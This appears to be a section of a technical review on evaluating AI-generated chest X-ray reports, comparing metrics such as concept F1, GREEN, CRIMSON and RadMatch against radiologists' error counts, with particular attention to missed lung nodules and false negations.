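The paper contradicts itself on which kinds of errors LLM-RG4 and PromptMRG made. Its text gives LLM-RG4 a recall of 0.562 and PromptMRG a precision of 0.568, but its table lists 0.562 as LLM-RG4's precision and 0.568 as PromptMRG's recall. F1 treats precision and recall alike, so it can't show whether the text or the table is right.

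Accuracy can. Let π be the share of all comparisons in which the reference report affirms the concept. The false negatives are then π(1 − R) of all comparisons and the false positives are π(R/P − R), so

1 − accuracy = π × (1 − 2R + R/P)

All seven systems faced the same reference reports, so π has to be the same for each. With the table's headings as printed, it ranges from 5.6% to 16.2%. With precision and recall exchanged, it is between 12.8% and 12.9% for every system. The text is therefore right, and the table has the two headings reversed for all seven systems. This is the corrected version:

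| Generator | Precision | Recall | F1, micro | F1, macro | π as printed | π after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-RG4 | 0.447 | 0.562 | 0.498 | 0.333 | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| R2GenGPT | 0.528 | 0.411 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Libra | 0.457 | 0.451 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| RGRG | 0.512 | 0.391 | 0.443 | 0.220 | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| PromptMRG | 0.568 | 0.327 | 0.415 | 0.178 | 7.4% | 12.9% |
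| MedKit | 0.481 | 0.317 | 0.382 | 0.164 | 8.5% | 12.9% |
| XrayGPT | 0.209 | 0.091 | 0.127 | 0.045 | 5.6% | 12.8% |

PromptMRG misses two thirds of the findings, although the printed headings make it look like the system that misses the fewest. Only LLM-RG4 detects more than half. R2GenGPT scores slightly higher than Libra on micro-averaged F1 but detects fewer findings and has a lower macro-average.

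Zhang and colleagues don't give the generators' scores for individual concepts, so readers can't tell how many nodules LLM-RG4 missed. Newer generators such as ARIVE have higher averages, but those averages are for the 14-concept list, which is too different for a direct comparison.

### Lung lesions and pleural effusions in one system

*RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) publishes a result for each concept. Its system first searches a database of about 243,000 short phrases, which a language model extracted from the training reports, and retrieves those that fit the X-ray. Another language model then turns these phrases into a report. The results below are for the retrieved phrases, not the finished reports. The finished reports probably differ little, because recall over all concepts only falls from 0.681 to 0.671 when the phrases are turned into a report.

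The first column of numbers, the share of the 3,858 test images with each finding, is calculated from the other figures.

| Finding | Share of images | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 36% | 0.602 | 0.844 | 0.703 | 0.684 | 0.742 |
| Pleural effusion | 32% | 0.604 | 0.895 | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.779 |
| Lung lesion | 7% | 0.313 | 0.191 | 0.237 | 0.969 | 0.915 |
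| Fracture | 6% | 0.201 | 0.191 | 0.196 | 0.954 | 0.911 |
| Consolidation | 5% | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.957 | 0.918 |
| Pneumothorax | 2% | 0.277 | 0.615 | 0.382 | 0.967 | 0.960 |

Radiologists affirmed a lung lesion on about 270 images. The system found about 50 of these and reported a lesion on about 110 other images. It found nearly nine in ten effusions. Yet its accuracy is higher for lung lesions (0.915) than for effusions (0.779), because accuracy also counts correct negatives.

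Park and colleagues report a micro-averaged F1 of 0.585 for the finished reports, the highest in their comparison. The system still missed four out of five lung lesions, which the F1 alone does not reveal.

### A higher average with fewer findings

In *CheXPoT* (November 2026), Guo, Ansari and Youssef describe a program that corrects generated reports. It splits a report into claims, checks them against the output of an image classifier, and rewrites the report without the claims that the classifier doesn't support. They tested it on 4,145 images from CheXpert Plus, a collection from Stanford. For reports by MedGemma-4B, an openly available medical model, micro-averaged F1 rose from 0.230 to 0.494, even though the system found fewer abnormalities.

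The published recall and the number of cases for each label give these approximate counts:

| Label | Cases | Found before correction | Found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding" | 3,210 | 465 | 2,157 |
| Support devices | 630 | 546 | 483 |
| The 12 abnormalities together | 2,012 | 656 | 424 |
| Lung lesion alone | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Fracture alone | 56 | 0 | 0 |

"No finding" accounts for more than half of the positive labels, and most of the improvement comes from it. For the 12 abnormalities alone, pooled F1 rises only from about 0.18 to 0.23, while recall falls from 33% to 21%. The correction is still useful because it removes about 3,300 false alarms for these abnormalities, though it also loses about 230 real findings. Some radiologists would accept that trade, but readers can't see it from the headline figure of 0.494.

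After the correction, MAIRA-2, a generator from 2024, found 4 of the 50 lung lesions, down from 6. Its F1 for lung lesions still rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11, because it produced fewer false alarms.

Fifty lesions is a small sample, but the upper end of a 95% interval for 1 out of 50 is still only about 10%. The reference labels add some uncertainty because Guo and colleagues used only the findings section of each radiologist's report. If a radiologist mentioned a nodule only in the impression, mentioning it in the generated report counts as a false positive.

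### SPEC-CXR and its 122 entities

The 14-concept list has a single label for lung lesions. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) at Lunit, a medical AI company in Seoul (not the group that developed CXR-LLaVA), use a much finer list in *SPEC-CXR*. Three radiologists compiled its 89 findings and 33 possible diagnoses, which the researchers call entities. The list has separate entries for a nodule or mass in the lung, a mass in the pleura, an opacity at the hilum, and a mass or swollen lymph nodes in the mediastinum. Most regions of the body also have an "other" entry for anything unlisted.

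The researchers used a language model to check whether the list's entries accounted for every sentence in a report. The entries did so in 81.9% of MIMIC-CXR test reports, compared with 56.8% for the 14-concept list. A list of 210 terms from PadChest reached 73.7%, so length alone doesn't guarantee coverage.

SPEC-CXR scores a generated report in one step. A language model receives both reports and the list, and returns four judgements for each entity:

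- presence: true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative
- location: whether the two reports agree on where the finding is
- severity: whether they agree on how bad it is
- comparison: whether the generated report invents or omits a comparison with an earlier X-ray

In the paper's example, the radiologist describes a small pneumothorax on the right, a normal-sized heart and a broken rib. The generated report has the pneumothorax on the left, a mildly enlarged heart and no acute bone findings. The pneumothorax counts as a true positive with the wrong location, the heart as a false positive and the rib as a false negative. Over a test set, each entity gets an F1 for presence and an accuracy for each of the other three judgements.

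Lee and colleagues used SPEC-CXR to compare three generators, CXRReportGen, MAIRA-2 and Med-Gemini, on 2,347 studies from MIMIC-CXR. They merged the 122 entities into 15 groups for a chart. In 9 groups, all three generators had an F1 below 0.2 for presence. Med-Gemini was the best overall but did worse than the other two on bones and joints, the only weak area the text names. All three did relatively well on location and severity, but SPEC-CXR, like CLEAR, scores these only for findings that a generator got right.

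The low F1 values call for some caution because many of the 122 entities are rare, which alone lowers F1. The language model also makes mistakes. In a manual check of 50 pairs of reports, it was right on presence in 91.8% of cases, location in 87.2%, severity in 84.5% and comparison in 75.3%. For example, if a report began by naming an earlier X-ray, the model treated every later sentence as a comparison. All three generators predate 2026, so the results don't describe the newest systems.

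One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that SPEC-CXR gives a missed pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, the same weight as a missed mild atelectasis. Lee and colleagues replied that adding weights would be easy, but that meaningful ones would have to reflect why the patient had the X-ray. That is a fair answer for a total score. Weighting matters less when each entity has its own F1, because readers can look up the findings they care about.

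### Leaving out a finding and denying it

A generated report can miss a nodule by not mentioning it or by stating that there is none. Concept F1 counts both as false negatives, but a doctor may be less likely to check the image for a nodule after reading that there is none than after reading a report that doesn't mention nodules.

The best data on this come from CT rather than X-rays. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned*, studied chest CT reports, in which radiologists used 71% of their statements to say that something was absent. They counted false negations, in which a generated report denies a finding the radiologist affirmed. Three earlier CT report generators made 33 to 64 false negations per 100 reports and recovered only 11% to 25% of the findings in the reference reports.

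The researchers' own system decides whether to affirm, deny or omit each finding before it writes the report. It treats a false denial as four times as bad as omitting a denial that the radiologist included. With this rule, it made 20.5 false denials per 100 reports. When the researchers had it deny every finding it rated less than 20% likely, the number rose to 52.8, and the reports became more than four times as long.

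A low count of false negations isn't always a good sign. In one experiment, Li and colleagues removed the signals that specified what the system should write in each part of the report. False negations fell to 12.9 per 100 reports, but the F1 for positive findings also fell, from 0.429 to 0.121. A system that writes little makes few false negations, so researchers need to publish this count with recall.

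On two newer metrics, generated reports even scored higher when they denied a finding that was present than when they didn't mention it. Li and colleagues examined 7,820 reports and found a difference of 1.0 point out of 100 on GREEN, in which a language model lists a report's errors, and 0.6 on RaTEScore.

Generated chest X-ray reports probably omit a nodule more often than they wrongly deny one, because radiologists rarely write "no nodule" and generators learn from their reports. But a sentence such as "the lungs are clear" denies a nodule without naming it, and an extractor may record that as no mention. Researchers can already track explicit denials, because CheXbert separates "negative" from "blank" and the two can be counted separately before they are merged for F1.

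### Why generators miss rare findings

Generators see relatively few lung lesions in training. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of clinicians' reasoning about chest X-rays, contains 34,943 mentions of an enlarged heart and 347 of lung nodules, masses and similar lesions. The imbalance is less extreme in MIMIC-CXR, which has about 6,000 studies positive for a lung lesion.

Rarity alone is a weak explanation, however. In RA-RRG's test set, pneumothorax was less common than lung lesions, but the system found 62% of pneumothoraces and 19% of lesions. In MIMIC-CXR as a whole, radiologists affirmed pneumothorax only somewhat more often than lung lesions. The two findings differ more in how often radiologists rule them out. Radiologists affirm or deny a pneumothorax in nearly a quarter of studies and a lung lesion in about 3%, so a generator has far more training examples that state whether a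 pneumothorax is present. This may explain the gap, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

Lung lesions can also be very small. Park and colleagues' image encoders work at 518 by 518 pixels, so if the X-ray covers 40 cm, an 8 mm nodule is only about ten pixels wide. It may be behind a rib or the heart as well. *Seeing What Matters* (2026) describes a generator, LePaX, that examines suspicious areas at high resolution. Its precision on MIMIC-CXR is 0.595 and its recall is 0.479, so it still misses about half of all findings. These averages don't show whether the close-ups help with nodules.

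CT results suggest that generators detect a finding better when it is easier to see. In *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026), a CT report generator finds 78% of lung nodules with a precision of 0.67. CT shows the lungs in thin slices, without ribs in front of them. But nodules are also much more common in CT reports than in X-ray reports, so a CT generator has more examples to learn from. Comparing CT and X-ray results can't separate the effect of visibility from the effect of having more examples.

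Standard training may also give too little weight to findings, because a language model learns to predict the next word and a missed nodule affects only a few words in a report. Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention*, trained a small generator with and without extra guidance towards the lungs and heart. The two versions had practically the same word-prediction error throughout training, but the micro-averaged F1 over 14 concepts was 0.316 with guidance and 0.170 without it.

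Finally, the reference reports don't always match the image the generator receives. Radiologists often have a side view and earlier X-rays, and they may mention a nodule that is barely visible from the front. Better training wouldn't let a system find something its image doesn't show. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, their system missed a pleural effusion with only the frontal image but found it once they added the side view.

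Muñiz-De-León and colleagues point out that radiologists also leave out visible findings they consider irrelevant given the patient's history. An old, harmless nodule is a likely example. A generator trained on such reports learns to leave nodules out, and one that mentions the nodule anyway gets a false positive.

Given the result for pneumothorax, poor visibility and too little training on nodules seem to explain the low recall better than rarity alone. A good test would measure recall by nodule size on X-rays with CT-confirmed nodules, using generators trained on different numbers of examples. If recall stayed low for large, obvious masses, small size could not be the main cause.

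### Concept F1 as a training reward

If rewarding accuracy teaches a system to say too little, rewarding F1 should help. With N findings in the reference reports and A findings affirmed by the generator, F1 is 2TP / (N + A). Affirming one more finding that is present with probability q adds q to the expected true positives and 1 to A. This raises F1 whenever

q > F1 / 2

If a system is rewarded for pooled (micro-averaged) F1 and its F1 is 0.6, it should affirm any concept that is more than 30% likely. Under a reward for accuracy, the threshold would be 50%. If the reward were F1 for lung lesions alone, and that F1 were 0.24, the system should mention a lesion that is more than 12% likely. A micro-averaged reward therefore still discourages a system from mentioning faint nodules, and a macro-averaged reward does so less.

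Park and colleagues' system has a similar problem even without such a reward. Unlike most report generators, it has an adjustable cut-off, and it retrieves a phrase only if its estimated probability is above 0.4. They chose that value because it gave the highest F1, computed for each report and then averaged. A single cut-off chosen this way suits the common findings. A lower cut-off for phrases about nodules would probably find more nodules but also produce more false alarms.

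*REVA-PO* (2026) reports that training repeatedly broke down early when F1 from the CheXpert labels was used as a reward. The researchers had their generator write four reports for each of 2,130 cases, and this F1 varied widely among the four. One reason may be that a single report affirms few findings. If the radiologist affirms only a nodule, a generated report scores 1 for mentioning just the nodule, 0.67 for adding one false finding and 0 for leaving the nodule out. The researchers went back to BLEU, which changes more gradually but has all the faults of word matching.

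Combining F1 with other rewards seems more stable. *EditGRPO* (2025) first rewarded its generator for RadGraph and RaTEScore alone, and the generator's macro-averaged F1 on the Indiana University X-rays fell from 0.053 to 0.036. Adding micro-averaged F1 to the reward raised the macro-averaged score to 0.061. An extra bonus for correctly reporting rare conditions, which should have helped most with findings like nodules, lowered it to 0.055. With scores this low, a handful of reports could account for the differences, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether such bonuses work.

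Results from CT are more encouraging. *Astra* (2026) reports that training with rewards helped most on difficult cases and reduced errors on rare findings, although the results depended heavily on the design of the reward. For chest X-rays, *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that checks the findings in each anatomical region separately. The system has to describe every region before it writes the report, which makes it harder to earn a high reward by describing the heart well and skipping the top of the lung.

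## Tests of the scores against planted errors and radiologists' judgements

A score helps in choosing between report generators only if it ranks better reports above worse ones. Researchers have tested concept F1 and alternative scores in two ways. They plant an error in a correct report and check whether the score falls, or they ask radiologists to count the errors in a set of reports and compare the ranking by error count with the ranking by score.

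### Significant errors and harmless rewordings

ReEvalMed, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a score falls when a report contains an error that could change diagnosis or treatment, and whether the score holds steady when a report differs from the reference only in harmless ways, such as using a synonym. Each test has 200 pairs of reports, all drawn from MIMIC-CXR, and clinicians helped to develop the criteria.

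The pairs cover 12 aspects of a report. For location, severity, description and comparison with an earlier image, the errors are omitted, invented or incorrect details. The other eight aspects are negation, type of scan, size or distance, contradiction, uncertainty, terminology, noise and style.

Concept F1 can detect only a few of these errors, such as a reversed negation or a missing finding. A wrong side, size or comparison leaves "lung lesion" positive in both reports, so the score doesn't change.

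Lu, Li and colleagues (June 2026) ran 11 scores and 8 language models on these pairs in *Beyond Scalar Scores*. ReEvalMed requires a yes-or-no answer, so for each score they chose the cut-off that maximised the weaker of its two results. The last three rows of the table show general language models, which they prompted to list the differences between two reports and grade each one.

| Score or model | Significant errors detected | Harmless differences accepted |
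|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| RadGraph | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| CheXbert | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |

Random guessing would give about 50% in both columns, so the CheXbert score does no better than chance. BLEU does much worse than chance because a harmless rewording can change many words, while a dangerous error can change only one.

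GREEN, RadFact and CRIMSON also use language models. GREEN counts errors in six categories, and RadFact checks whether each statement in one report follows from the other report. CRIMSON compares abnormal findings, accounts for the patient's age and the reason for the examination, and weights errors by clinical significance.

Most of the general models detected nearly every significant error but also classified harmless differences as significant. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well at both detecting significant errors and accepting harmless differences. Splitting the task into two steps, first finding the differences and then grading them, didn't solve the problem. It raised the share of harmless differences that GPT-5.1 accepted from 42.5% to 69.5%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84.0% to 51.0%. The scoring rule may exaggerate the problem a little. A pair counts as harmless only if the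 model lists at least one insignificant difference and no significant ones, so a model that correctly ignores a synonym gets no credit.

Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 4,000 synthetic pairs, which brought it to 78.5% and 70.5%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because to make the training pairs they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyze the test pairs and describe each kind of error, although they instructed it not to reuse the examples.

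### Single facts, negation and side

*RadSEM* describes a score that compares reports one fact at a time. A language model rewrites the findings section of each report as short sentences, each with one site and one finding. It then pairs sentences from the two reports but may not pair sentences that contradict each other, so "effusion" gets no credit against "no effusion". Because every sentence names a site, the score can also penalise a nodule reported in the wrong lung. Fixed code turns the matches into an F1 that gives abnormal findings more weight.

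The developers tested it on 2,448 real reports, each in five versions with increasing amounts of error. The score ordered 97.8% of all pairs of versions correctly, and ordered all five versions correctly for 81.9% of the reports. Kendall's tau was 0.957. The rest of these tests also use this measure, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. In a second test, the score rated a rewrite with synonyms higher than one with antonyms in 597 of 599 cases.

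These are very good results for negation, where word matching fails worst. But the developers designed both the score and the test, and knowing which reports are more corrupted doesn't show whether radiologists would consider one error worse than another.

Language models count false findings added to a report more accurately than real findings removed from it. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 add one to three false findings to reports on many kinds of scan, or remove one to three real ones. The models they tested as judges found most of the added findings, but all of them undercounted the missing ones when two or three had been removed. For GPT-4.1-mini, tau between the planted and detected number of errors was 0.87 to 0.91 for added findings and about 0.75 for missing ones. This weakness matters more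 here than the averages suggest, because a missed cancer is an omission.

### Six hospitals

In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) combined planted errors with human counts of errors. They took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR and then planted a few errors in a copy of the rewrite. The researchers scored this copy against the original report and against the clean rewrite. These two references have the same content, so a good score should give the same result against either.

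Six of the seven scores were significantly higher at every hospital when the styles matched. The exception was FineRadScore, for which GPT-4 counts the lines that need correcting. Concept F1 wasn't among the seven, but the related CheXbert similarity was. It compares the vectors that the CheXbert network computes for two reports, rather than the labels. Style affected it less than the other five scores that rose, though its average for the Saudi reports still went from 0.57 to 0.78. RadGraph F1 fell with differences in wording as slight as "within the acceptable range" for "normal".

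An internal medicine specialist and a radiology resident then each counted the errors in half of the reports. CheXbert similarity, measured against the original reports, had a rank correlation with their counts of 0.45 in Taiwan, 0.24 in Australia, and between −0.06 and 0.04 at the other four hospitals. RadGraph F1 had a negative correlation at four of the six. FineRadScore's correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.60. With only 40 reports per hospital, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so the differences between hospitals don't mean much, but four values near zero are still a poor result for CheXbert similarity.

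The planted errors provide little evidence about how the scores handle omissions. The examples in the instructions to GPT-4 were reversing a finding or changing its location, size, severity or implications, and none involved leaving a finding out without comment.

### Radiologists' error counts in ReXVal

ReXVal is the usual test set for comparing scores with radiologists' judgements. It has 50 MIMIC-CXR studies, each with the reference report and four candidate reports, and six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates. The candidates are real reports on other patients, chosen because they scored highly against the reference on one of four automatic scores, so their errors may differ from those in generated reports.

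When researchers pool all 200 candidates, the older scores seem to do fairly well. *RadMatch* lists a tau with the radiologists' total error counts of 0.57 for RadGraph F1, 0.61 for RadCliQ and 0.63 for GREEN. RadCliQ combines BLEU, CheXbert similarity, RadGraph F1 and another text measure in a formula that its developers fitted to radiologists' error counts. The list has no figure for CheXbert F1, but it gives 0.46 for SRR-BERT, a concept F1 with 55 concepts instead of 14. Even ROUGE-L, which only compares word sequences, reaches 0.56.

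In *RadRef* (November 2026), Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues objected to this way of testing. Across the pooled reports, the radiologists' error count correlates with report length alone at a tau of 0.546. Complicated X-rays lead to longer reports than normal ones do, with more chances for error. A score can therefore look good by separating difficult X-rays from easy ones, even if it doesn't separate good reports from bad ones.

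To avoid this, they compared only reports on the same X-ray. They counted how often the higher-scoring report was also the one in which radiologists had found fewer errors, leaving out tied scores. For BLEU, this share is 70.7% in the pooled data but 45.1% within one X-ray, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The next table combines their results with the pooled figures from *RadMatch*. The pooled column covers all kinds of error, while the others cover only omissions and false findings.

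| Score | Tau, pooled | Tau, same X-ray | Right order, omissions | Right order, false findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | no figure | 0.15 | 63.6% | 56.2% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 49.7% | 67.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.00 | 51.9% | 46.1% |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.36 | 55.8% | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.40 | 68.5% | 71.4% |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.48 | 68.7% | 77.7% |

CheXbert F1 did clearly better than chance on omissions but not on false findings. The reverse was true for RadGraph F1 and RadFact. Across omissions and false findings together, CheXbert F1 ordered 59.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9% for CRIMSON.

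The formula may partly explain why concept F1 tracks omissions better. Suppose a radiologist affirms N findings and a generated report contains only one mistake.

One finding omitted: F1 = 2(N − 1) / (2N − 1)

One finding invented: F1 = 2N / (2N + 1)

When an X-ray has two findings, omitting one lowers F1 to 0.67, while adding a false one lowers it to 0.80. On any single X-ray, leaving out a finding lowers F1 more than adding one. But RadGraph F1 uses the same kind of formula and shows the opposite pattern, so the formula can't fully explain the difference. RadGraph also matches anatomy and words that describe absent findings, so omitting a nodule removes only one or two words from a long list.

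### A score without a reference report

Schwartz and colleagues made the comparison to test their own score, RadRef, which needs no reference report. An image model estimates from the X-ray how likely each of 69 findings is, and a language model records which of them the report affirms, denies or leaves out. The report gains credit for claims that fit the estimates and loses credit for claims that contradict them. It loses no credit for an omission, but misses the credit it could have earned. Within one X-ray, RadRef put 70.2% of pairs in the right order for omissions and 69.8% for false findings, close to GREEN on both.

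Such a score can penalise a generated report for missing a nodule that the radiologist also missed, which no comparison of two texts can do. But it depends on the image model, and with a smaller model, MedGemma-4B, the ranking was slightly worse than chance. RadRef also weights findings by their relevance to the reason for the examination. Early lung cancers are often unexpected, and if the language model classes an unexpected nodule as "incidental", the nodule gets 0.09 of the weight of a finding that the doctor asked about.

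ReXVal's candidate reports didn't come from report generators, so Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists mark errors in 100 reports generated by MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad, and in radiologists' own reports on the same images. For omissions in the generated reports, CheXbert F1 put 64.2% of pairs in the same order as the first reader, the highest figure of any score and close to the second reader's 65.6%. Against the second reader, its figure was 51.6%, no better than chance. The test compared reports on different X-rays, a practice the researchers had criticised in ReXVal, and the two readers agreed only modestly. It is therefore only weak evidence that concept F1 ranks reports by omissions as well as other scores do.

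### When a higher concept F1 goes with more errors

Xu and colleagues built a larger set with RadEval. Radiologists marked significant and insignificant errors in three generated reports for each of 208 studies from three collections. In the pooled data, two of the nine scores, BLEU and CheXbert F1, tended to be higher for reports with more significant errors. BLEU's result could be due to chance. The correlation for CheXbert F1 was weak, with a tau of 0.074, but its interval excludes zero.

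For example, suppose the radiologist affirms a single finding on one X-ray and the generated report omits it. The report has one error and an F1 of 0. On another X-ray the radiologist affirms six findings, and the generated report includes four of them, omits two and adds one false finding. This report has three errors, but its F1 is 8 / (8 + 2 + 1) = 0.73. The report on the more abnormal X-ray therefore has more errors and a higher score.

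Within single studies, the ranking reverses. For significant omissions, tau with the error count was −0.503 for CheXbert F1 and −0.512 for SRR-BERT, but only −0.250 for GREEN. A negative value means that a higher score goes with fewer errors. These results are the best published evidence for concept F1, because omissions are the errors that matter most for cancer.

The comparison with GREEN isn't quite fair, because each figure covers only the studies in which the error count and that score varied between the three reports (89 studies for CheXbert F1 and 113 for GREEN). Concept F1 did well only on omissions. For false findings, wrong locations and wrong severity, none of the scores tracked the radiologists' counts reliably. For all significant errors together, GREEN, BERTScore (which compares word meanings) and BLEU did best within a study, but their correlations were weak, between −0.15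 and −0.20. Xu and colleagues recommend GREEN as the most reliable single score, with SRR-BERT second.

### Disagreement over which errors are significant

*RadMatch* introduces a test set of 300 CT reports on 100 studies, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each radiologist's report three times in a new style and planted up to seven errors in each version, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists from a group of four read each version without knowing what the model had planted.

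The radiologists logged 1,582 errors but rated only 29% of them significant. More than half of the logged errors were invented findings, and they considered 71% of those insignificant, often because an added finding was benign. Omissions made up 9%. The two readers of a report agreed fairly well on how many errors it contained (tau 0.69) but much less on how many were significant (0.40).

This limits every score, because none can agree closely with all the radiologists if they disagree over which errors matter. A score can still agree with each radiologist slightly better than they agree with each other, because it doesn't share their individual quirks. The developers' own score, also called RadMatch, has a tau of 0.45 with the significant errors, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON, 0.16 for GREEN and 0.13 for SRR-BERT. SRR-BERT's concepts come from chest X-rays, so abdominal scans are a poor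 test of it. Its tau is 0.23 for all errors on chest CT alone.

On omissions alone, no score's tau exceeded 0.18, although the radiologists agreed with each other at 0.66. The low values are unsurprising, because few of the studies had versions that differed in omissions and the researchers compared each score's overall value with the count of omissions. Still, they confirm that a good overall score doesn't mean a report left nothing out.

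### Language models as judges

Concept F1 gives every listed finding the same weight. GREEN and its successors use a language model to find the differences between two reports and, in most cases, to assess whether they matter. Unlike a score based on a fixed list, theirs can cover unlisted findings, penalise a wrong side or size, and ignore trivial differences. On ReXVal, GREEN and CRIMSON scores match radiologists' judgements clearly better than CheXbert F1 does, even among reports on the same X-ray.

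Such a judge's performance depends on the model and the test. Bologna and colleagues compared several judging methods on RadEval's error counts and on RaTE-Eval, a set in which experts gave reports of many kinds an overall mark from 0 to 5. With GPT-4.1-mini, adding up the errors that GREEN's prompt produced gave a tau of 0.561 on RadEval, compared with 0.332 for the usual GREEN score. On RaTE-Eval the usual score did better, with 0.420 against 0.197. FineRadScore's tau on RadEval was 0.173 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.378 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus, the GREEN score's tau fell from 0.441 without extended reasoning to 0.200 at the highest setting.

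Most judges in the same study also overcounted errors in reports with fewer than six and undercounted them in reports with more. They can rank reports roughly correctly and still give misleading error counts.

Computing requirements have become a smaller obstacle, at least for research. The RadMatch score takes 7 to 13 seconds per pair of chest X-ray reports with an open model on two consumer graphics cards. At that speed, scoring the official MIMIC-CXR test set would take 6 to 12 hours, or about half an hour with 32 pairs in parallel. Commercial models are easier to set up, but hospitals may not be allowed to send reports to them.

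Repeated runs can give different results. When the RadMatch team ran CRIMSON five times on the same pairs, only 62% of the ReXVal reports and 19% of the CT reports got the same score in every run. For their own score, the figures were 99.5% and 76% over four runs. Changing the model also changes the number of errors counted. With three different judges, RadMatch found 1.41, 1.46 and 1.62 errors per report on ReXVal, although all three ranked the reports about equally well. Two published results are therefore comparable only if both used the same judge, just as two concept F1 scores are comparable only if both used the same extractor. An open model can at least be kept unchanged for years.

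It can also be hard to see why a report scored as it did. GREEN describes its errors in words but doesn't link them to sentences. RadMatch stores every matched pair of findings and every grade, so a radiologist can overrule any of them. When radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed that only 75 of the 100 it had called significant were significant. The detailed record doesn't improve the ranking. When the same model was asked only for the number of significant errors, its answers agreed with radiologists about as well on ReXVal (0.81, against 0.79 for RadMatch).

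### Scores that reward silence

A score can correlate well with radiologists' judgements and still fail to penalise an empty report. On 150 MIMIC-CXR studies, Schwartz and colleagues compared a report without any findings with MAIRA-2's report. Counting ties as half, CRIMSON rated the empty report higher in 54.7% of cases, although it had the best agreement with radiologists on ReXVal. CheXbert F1 did so in 21.0% of cases and GREEN in 10.7%.

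Error counts have a similar weakness. *RadMatch* compares ten chest X-ray report generators on MIMIC-CXR with a fixed report that describes only normal findings. The fixed report has 2.53 significant errors per study, and the best generator has 2.08. Only three of the ten do significantly better than the fixed report, which misses every cancer. A generator that finds one real nodule and invents one effusion makes as many errors on that X-ray as the fixed report does. Concept F1 gives the fixed report zero for every abnormality, which is closer to how a doctor looking for cancer would judge it.

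### Two reports that quiz each other

Dua, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically Grounded Agent-based Report Evaluation*, introduce ICARE, which replaces the concept list with questions. A language model writes one set of multiple-choice questions from the reference report and another from the generated report. It then answers every question twice, once from each report, and the score is the share of matching answers. Agreement on questions from the reference report shows how much of the radiologist's content the generated report preserves, which corresponds to recall, though Dua and colleagues call it precision. Agreement on questions from the generated report shows how much of that report's content the reference supports.

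The model discards any question that it can answer correctly without a report. That should favour questions about unusual findings, because a model can often guess that an X-ray shows no nodule but can't guess that there is one in the left upper lobe. The two sets of questions also separate omissions from inventions. All three report generators in the study scored lower on questions from the reference reports, so they left out more than they made up.

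Six clinicians compared pairs of generated reports on 154 X-rays, with three opinions on each. Their preferences correlated better with ICARE scores than with the older scores, including GREEN and RadGraph F1. The clinicians often chose "can't say" when the ICARE scores were close, as one would expect.

ICARE's average scores over a whole data set are stable, with a standard deviation below 1% between runs. Scores for single reports vary more, because they can change when new questions are used. Most reports had a standard deviation of up to 15 points, and nearly 6% had one above 20. ICARE also gives more weight to findings with more questions. Dua and colleagues suggest that topics with few questions have less clinical impact because they are rare or subtle. That reasoning fails for lung cancer, since a small nodule is rare and subtle but may be the most important finding on the X-ray.

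### How many cancers the test sets contain

Banerjee, Schwartz, Xu and their colleagues give the number of reports and the kinds of error in their test sets, but not the number of nodules, masses or cancers. The table therefore gives estimates based on two assumed rates, taken from other data: 2.7%, the share of all MIMIC-CXR studies with an affirmed lung lesion, and 7%, the share in the test images that Park and colleagues used.

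| Test set | Studies | Lung lesions expected at 2.7% | Lung lesions expected at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| Schwartz and colleagues' reader test | 100 | 3 | 7 |
| RadEval's expert set | 208 | 6 | 15 |
| ReXamine-Global | 240 | 6 | 17 |

These figures are rough. The reader test may contain more lesions, because Schwartz and colleagues chose part of its source collection to include more abnormalities. The hospitals in ReXamine-Global may also differ from Boston. At the lower rate, there is a one in four chance that ReXVal contains no lung lesions.

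A lesion is also informative only if some candidate reports mention it and others don't. If RadEval's set has six lesions and the generators miss four in five of them, only three or four of the 18 reports on those X-rays mention the lesion. Leaving lesions out of a score would then not visibly change any correlation computed over all 624 reports.

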